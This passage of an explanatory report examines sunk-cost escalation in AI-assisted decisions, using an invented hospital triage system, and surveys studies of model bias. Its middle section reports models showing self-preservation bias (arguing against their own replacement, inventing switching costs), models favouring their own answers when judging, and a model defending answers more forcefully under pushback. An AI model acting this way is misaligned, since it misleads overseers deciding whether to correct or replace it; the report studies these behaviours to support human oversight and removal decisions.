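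The model did not escalate when it played the executive in Staw's experiment by itself. It gave an average of $4.65 million out of $20 million to the division it had chosen after bad results, and $14.41 million after good ones. As an adviser, it rejected every plan to put more money into a failing division. But it also supported only 12.6 percent of plans to move the money to the better division, so it may simply have been wary of any plan after bad results.

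Escalation appeared when two copies of the model discussed the decision. They escalated in 99.2 percent of trials as equals, and in 46.2 percent when one decided and the other only advised. This suggests that adding a second AI opinion can make a decision worse, but the evidence is weak. Every pair saw bad results, so their choices can't be compared with those of pairs that saw good ones. The study also gives one division's average share of the money as 46 percent in one group, 99 percent in the other and 49 percent overall. The groups were almost equal in size, so the overall average should be about 73 percent, and at least one of these figures is wrong.

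In the last study, the model played an executive who had championed a failing division for over 20 years, held stock options tied to it, was getting divorced, and had a child's college fees to pay. The model gave that division an average of 69 percent of a $50 million budget. The study had no version without these pressures, so it is hard to say how much they mattered. The stock options also gave the executive a selfish reason to invest, so the model may have been playing the role well rather than making an error.

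Three studies from 2026 confirm that models rarely escalate when a question sets out all the facts:

- Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested seven models from four developers. All seven leaned slightly away from escalation, although with only five scenarios this could be chance. Longer reasoning did not reliably reduce bias.
- Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found no sunk-cost effect in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, even when the instructions named the bias. However, the scenarios stated that stopping was more cost-effective, which made the right answer easy.
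- Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, tested Jev, a model that returns a choice and its probabilities instead of text. It declined to invest in all 2,000 responses. But when money had already been spent, the probability it gave to investing rose by 5 to 9 percentage points. This could matter if other software acts on the probability and not on the choice.

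Models do worse when they have to notice for themselves that an approach is failing. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, gave nine models a record of ten unsuccessful search steps and asked them to continue. Eight were less likely to change strategy than after an equally long record of irrelevant searches. The rate of switching fell by 5 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol, by 15 points for Claude Opus 5, and from 87 to 23.5 percent for Qwen3-Next.

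All the models except Qwen3-Next still changed strategy more than 80 percent of the time. Whether the instructions described the earlier work as the model's own or someone else's also made no detectable difference, which counts against self-justification as the cause. The models may simply have followed the leads they had.

Results from other long tasks are mixed. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), two models stuck with a goal in a computer game about as much as people did, while others were far more or far less persistent. *OdysseyArena* (2026) examined 47 failed attempts by Gemini 3 Pro Preview and found 13 in which the model kept repeating invalid actions after learning that they had failed. GPT-5.4 tended to make the opposite mistake in *PlanBench-XL* (2026), giving up in 77 percent of one group of failures even though its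 instructions said that every task was solvable.

Telling a model to avoid bias may not help. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave this instruction to three older models, which then did slightly worse on questions about judgment, including some on sunk costs and status quo bias.

### When an AI system advises on its own future

The hospital group might ask the AI system to summarize complaints about its own rankings, or to compare itself with a replacement. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of comparison in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*. They showed 23 models the test scores of a system in use and of a proposed replacement that was better on average. Each model gave its recommendation twice, once in the role of the existing system and once as the replacement.

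Because the scores were identical, the researchers counted a model as biased if it recommended no change in the first role and a change in the second. Thirteen of the 23 models did this in more than 40 percent of scenarios. The rate was 61.3 percent for GPT-5.2 and 3.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When playing the existing system, biased models often brought up switching costs and risks that the scenario had not mentioned, but when playing the replacement, they dismissed the same costs as minor.

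Some of this caution was reasonable. When models compared the two systems as outsiders, they also often preferred the existing one if the difference was small. But when the existing system was a known security risk, six models that the researchers tested further were still biased in 31 to 78 percent of scenarios.

A low rate does not prove good judgment either. In a separate test with real scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by nearly any rival, including some with lower scores. An organization that relied on its advice might replace a system it should have kept.

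A model could produce these results without wanting to survive. The researchers assigned the roles, and a model may argue for its assigned side as an actor would. The reason hardly matters to the hospital group, because the advice is unreliable either way.

A similar problem arises if the AI system grades its own work. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 medical questions from doctors and then rank all eight answers to each one. Every model favored its own answers, ranking them 1.22 places higher on average than the other models did. The bias appeared even though the answers were anonymous, so removing names does not solve the problem, and revealing who wrote each answer reduced the bias only slightly. Ansari and colleagues recommend using judges from several model families.

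Questioning the system directly may not help much either. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study of 72 consultants who tried to check answers from GPT-4, a 2023 model. The harder they pushed back, the more intensely it defended its answers. Newer models may behave differently, but Walsh's advice to check answers outside the chat is easy to follow.

In the invented example, a summary of complaints that left out 54 percent of the harm would be enough to keep the system in place. The hospital group should assign people to read a random sample of the original complaints and, if it needs help with the rest, use a model from a different developer.

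### Why removal may be easier than with older software

The Post Office could not quickly replace Horizon because the system was unique to it. Many AI models are easier to replace because they take instructions in ordinary language, several suppliers sell similar ones, and an organization can often connect a different model to the same software. The Pentagon, for example, replaced Claude sooner than some had predicted.

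Going back to an earlier version can be faster still, as when OpenAI withdrew a faulty update to GPT-4o within days. Both advantages shrink as people build more around a particular model.

A quick replacement helps only if the new model lacks the same fault. If the hospital group's substitute also caused 1.4 of harm a month, switching to it would be worth −16.8, much worse than keeping the old system. The group would do better to switch the system off without replacing it, which would be worth −6 at worst. The fault may also lie in how people use the output. A different model would not help patients much if nurses still had no authority to overrule it.

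Easy removal can also become an excuse for delay. A manager who could switch models in a week may feel no need to decide today, and each month of delay costs the hospital group 1.2.

### Removal triggers set before deployment

A removal trigger is a stopping rule for a system in use. Before installation, the hospital group would decide how much harm would lead it to pause or remove the system. Researchers have not tested such triggers for AI. The nearest evidence is the experiment by Boulding and colleagues, in which fixed rules worked better than rules that executives set for themselves. Someone other than the system's owner should therefore write the trigger.

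The trigger should not require proof of harm. Suppose the group does not know whether the harm is 1.4 or 0.2 a month. If it is 0.2, keeping the system is worth 19.2, and removing it by mistake would lose 10.8. If it is 1.4, keeping the system by mistake would lose 18. The group should remove the system if it thinks there is more than a 37.5 percent chance that the higher figure is right.

The group should also decide in advance what to do if there is no evidence. Otherwise the easiest way to avoid the trigger is not to measure the harm. For example, the group could pause the system if nobody outside the owner's team has tested it in the past three months.

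### A rehearsed fallback and a second supplier

The hospital group could prepare for removal by regularly having nurses sort patients without the system, and by keeping a substitute partly ready. Suppose this cuts the cost of removal to 3 and the wait for the substitute to two months. Removing the system is then worth

22 × 0.8 − 3 = +14.6

This is better than the +12 that keeping the system seems to be worth when the harm is reported as 0.5, so the group would now remove it even if it believed the false report. The same preparation would also lead a manager who looked only six months ahead to remove the system, because by then removal would be worth +0.2 and keeping it would be worth −2.4.

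If preparation costs 2.4 over the two years and the group would remove a harmful system even without preparing, preparation is worthwhile only if there is at least a 39 percent chance of needing it. If the group would otherwise keep a harmful system because of a false report, a 10 percent chance is enough.

The group could keep a substitute ready by contracting with a second supplier. Having rival models at hand probably helped the Pentagon replace Claude. The group would still have to test the substitute on its own cases, since both models might have the same fault.

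No known experiment has tested a rehearsed fallback or a second supplier. The closest evidence is Keil, Truex and Mixon's finding that having an alternative weakens escalation, and the cases that led Johnson and colleagues to recommend planning a fallback early.

### Evaluators who do not report to the system's owner

OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says the company has supported independent pre-release evaluations since GPT-4. In late 2026, two developers went further and let evaluators work inside their companies.

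Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced in October that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR and three other organizations. These organizations can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

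Such access lets evaluators check a company's claims against evidence the public cannot see. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), reviewers of an Anthropic risk report had five passages missing from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. An evaluator with similar access at the hospital group could compare the owner's estimate of harm with the original cases.

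Evaluators can depend on the companies they examine even when nobody pays them. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but that companies have provided access to their models and free use of them. The companies also approved which non-public information METR could disclose in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). An evaluator that will need a company's cooperation again has some reason to avoid a dispute with it.

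It is too early to know whether embedded evaluators make companies more likely to withdraw a harmful model. Outside reports have helped leaders end older projects, but in Boulding and colleagues' experiment, better information alone did little.

These evaluators examine the companies that develop AI, so a hospital group would have to arrange its own evaluator. That evaluator's findings would have more effect if the removal trigger were based on them rather than on the owner's measurements.
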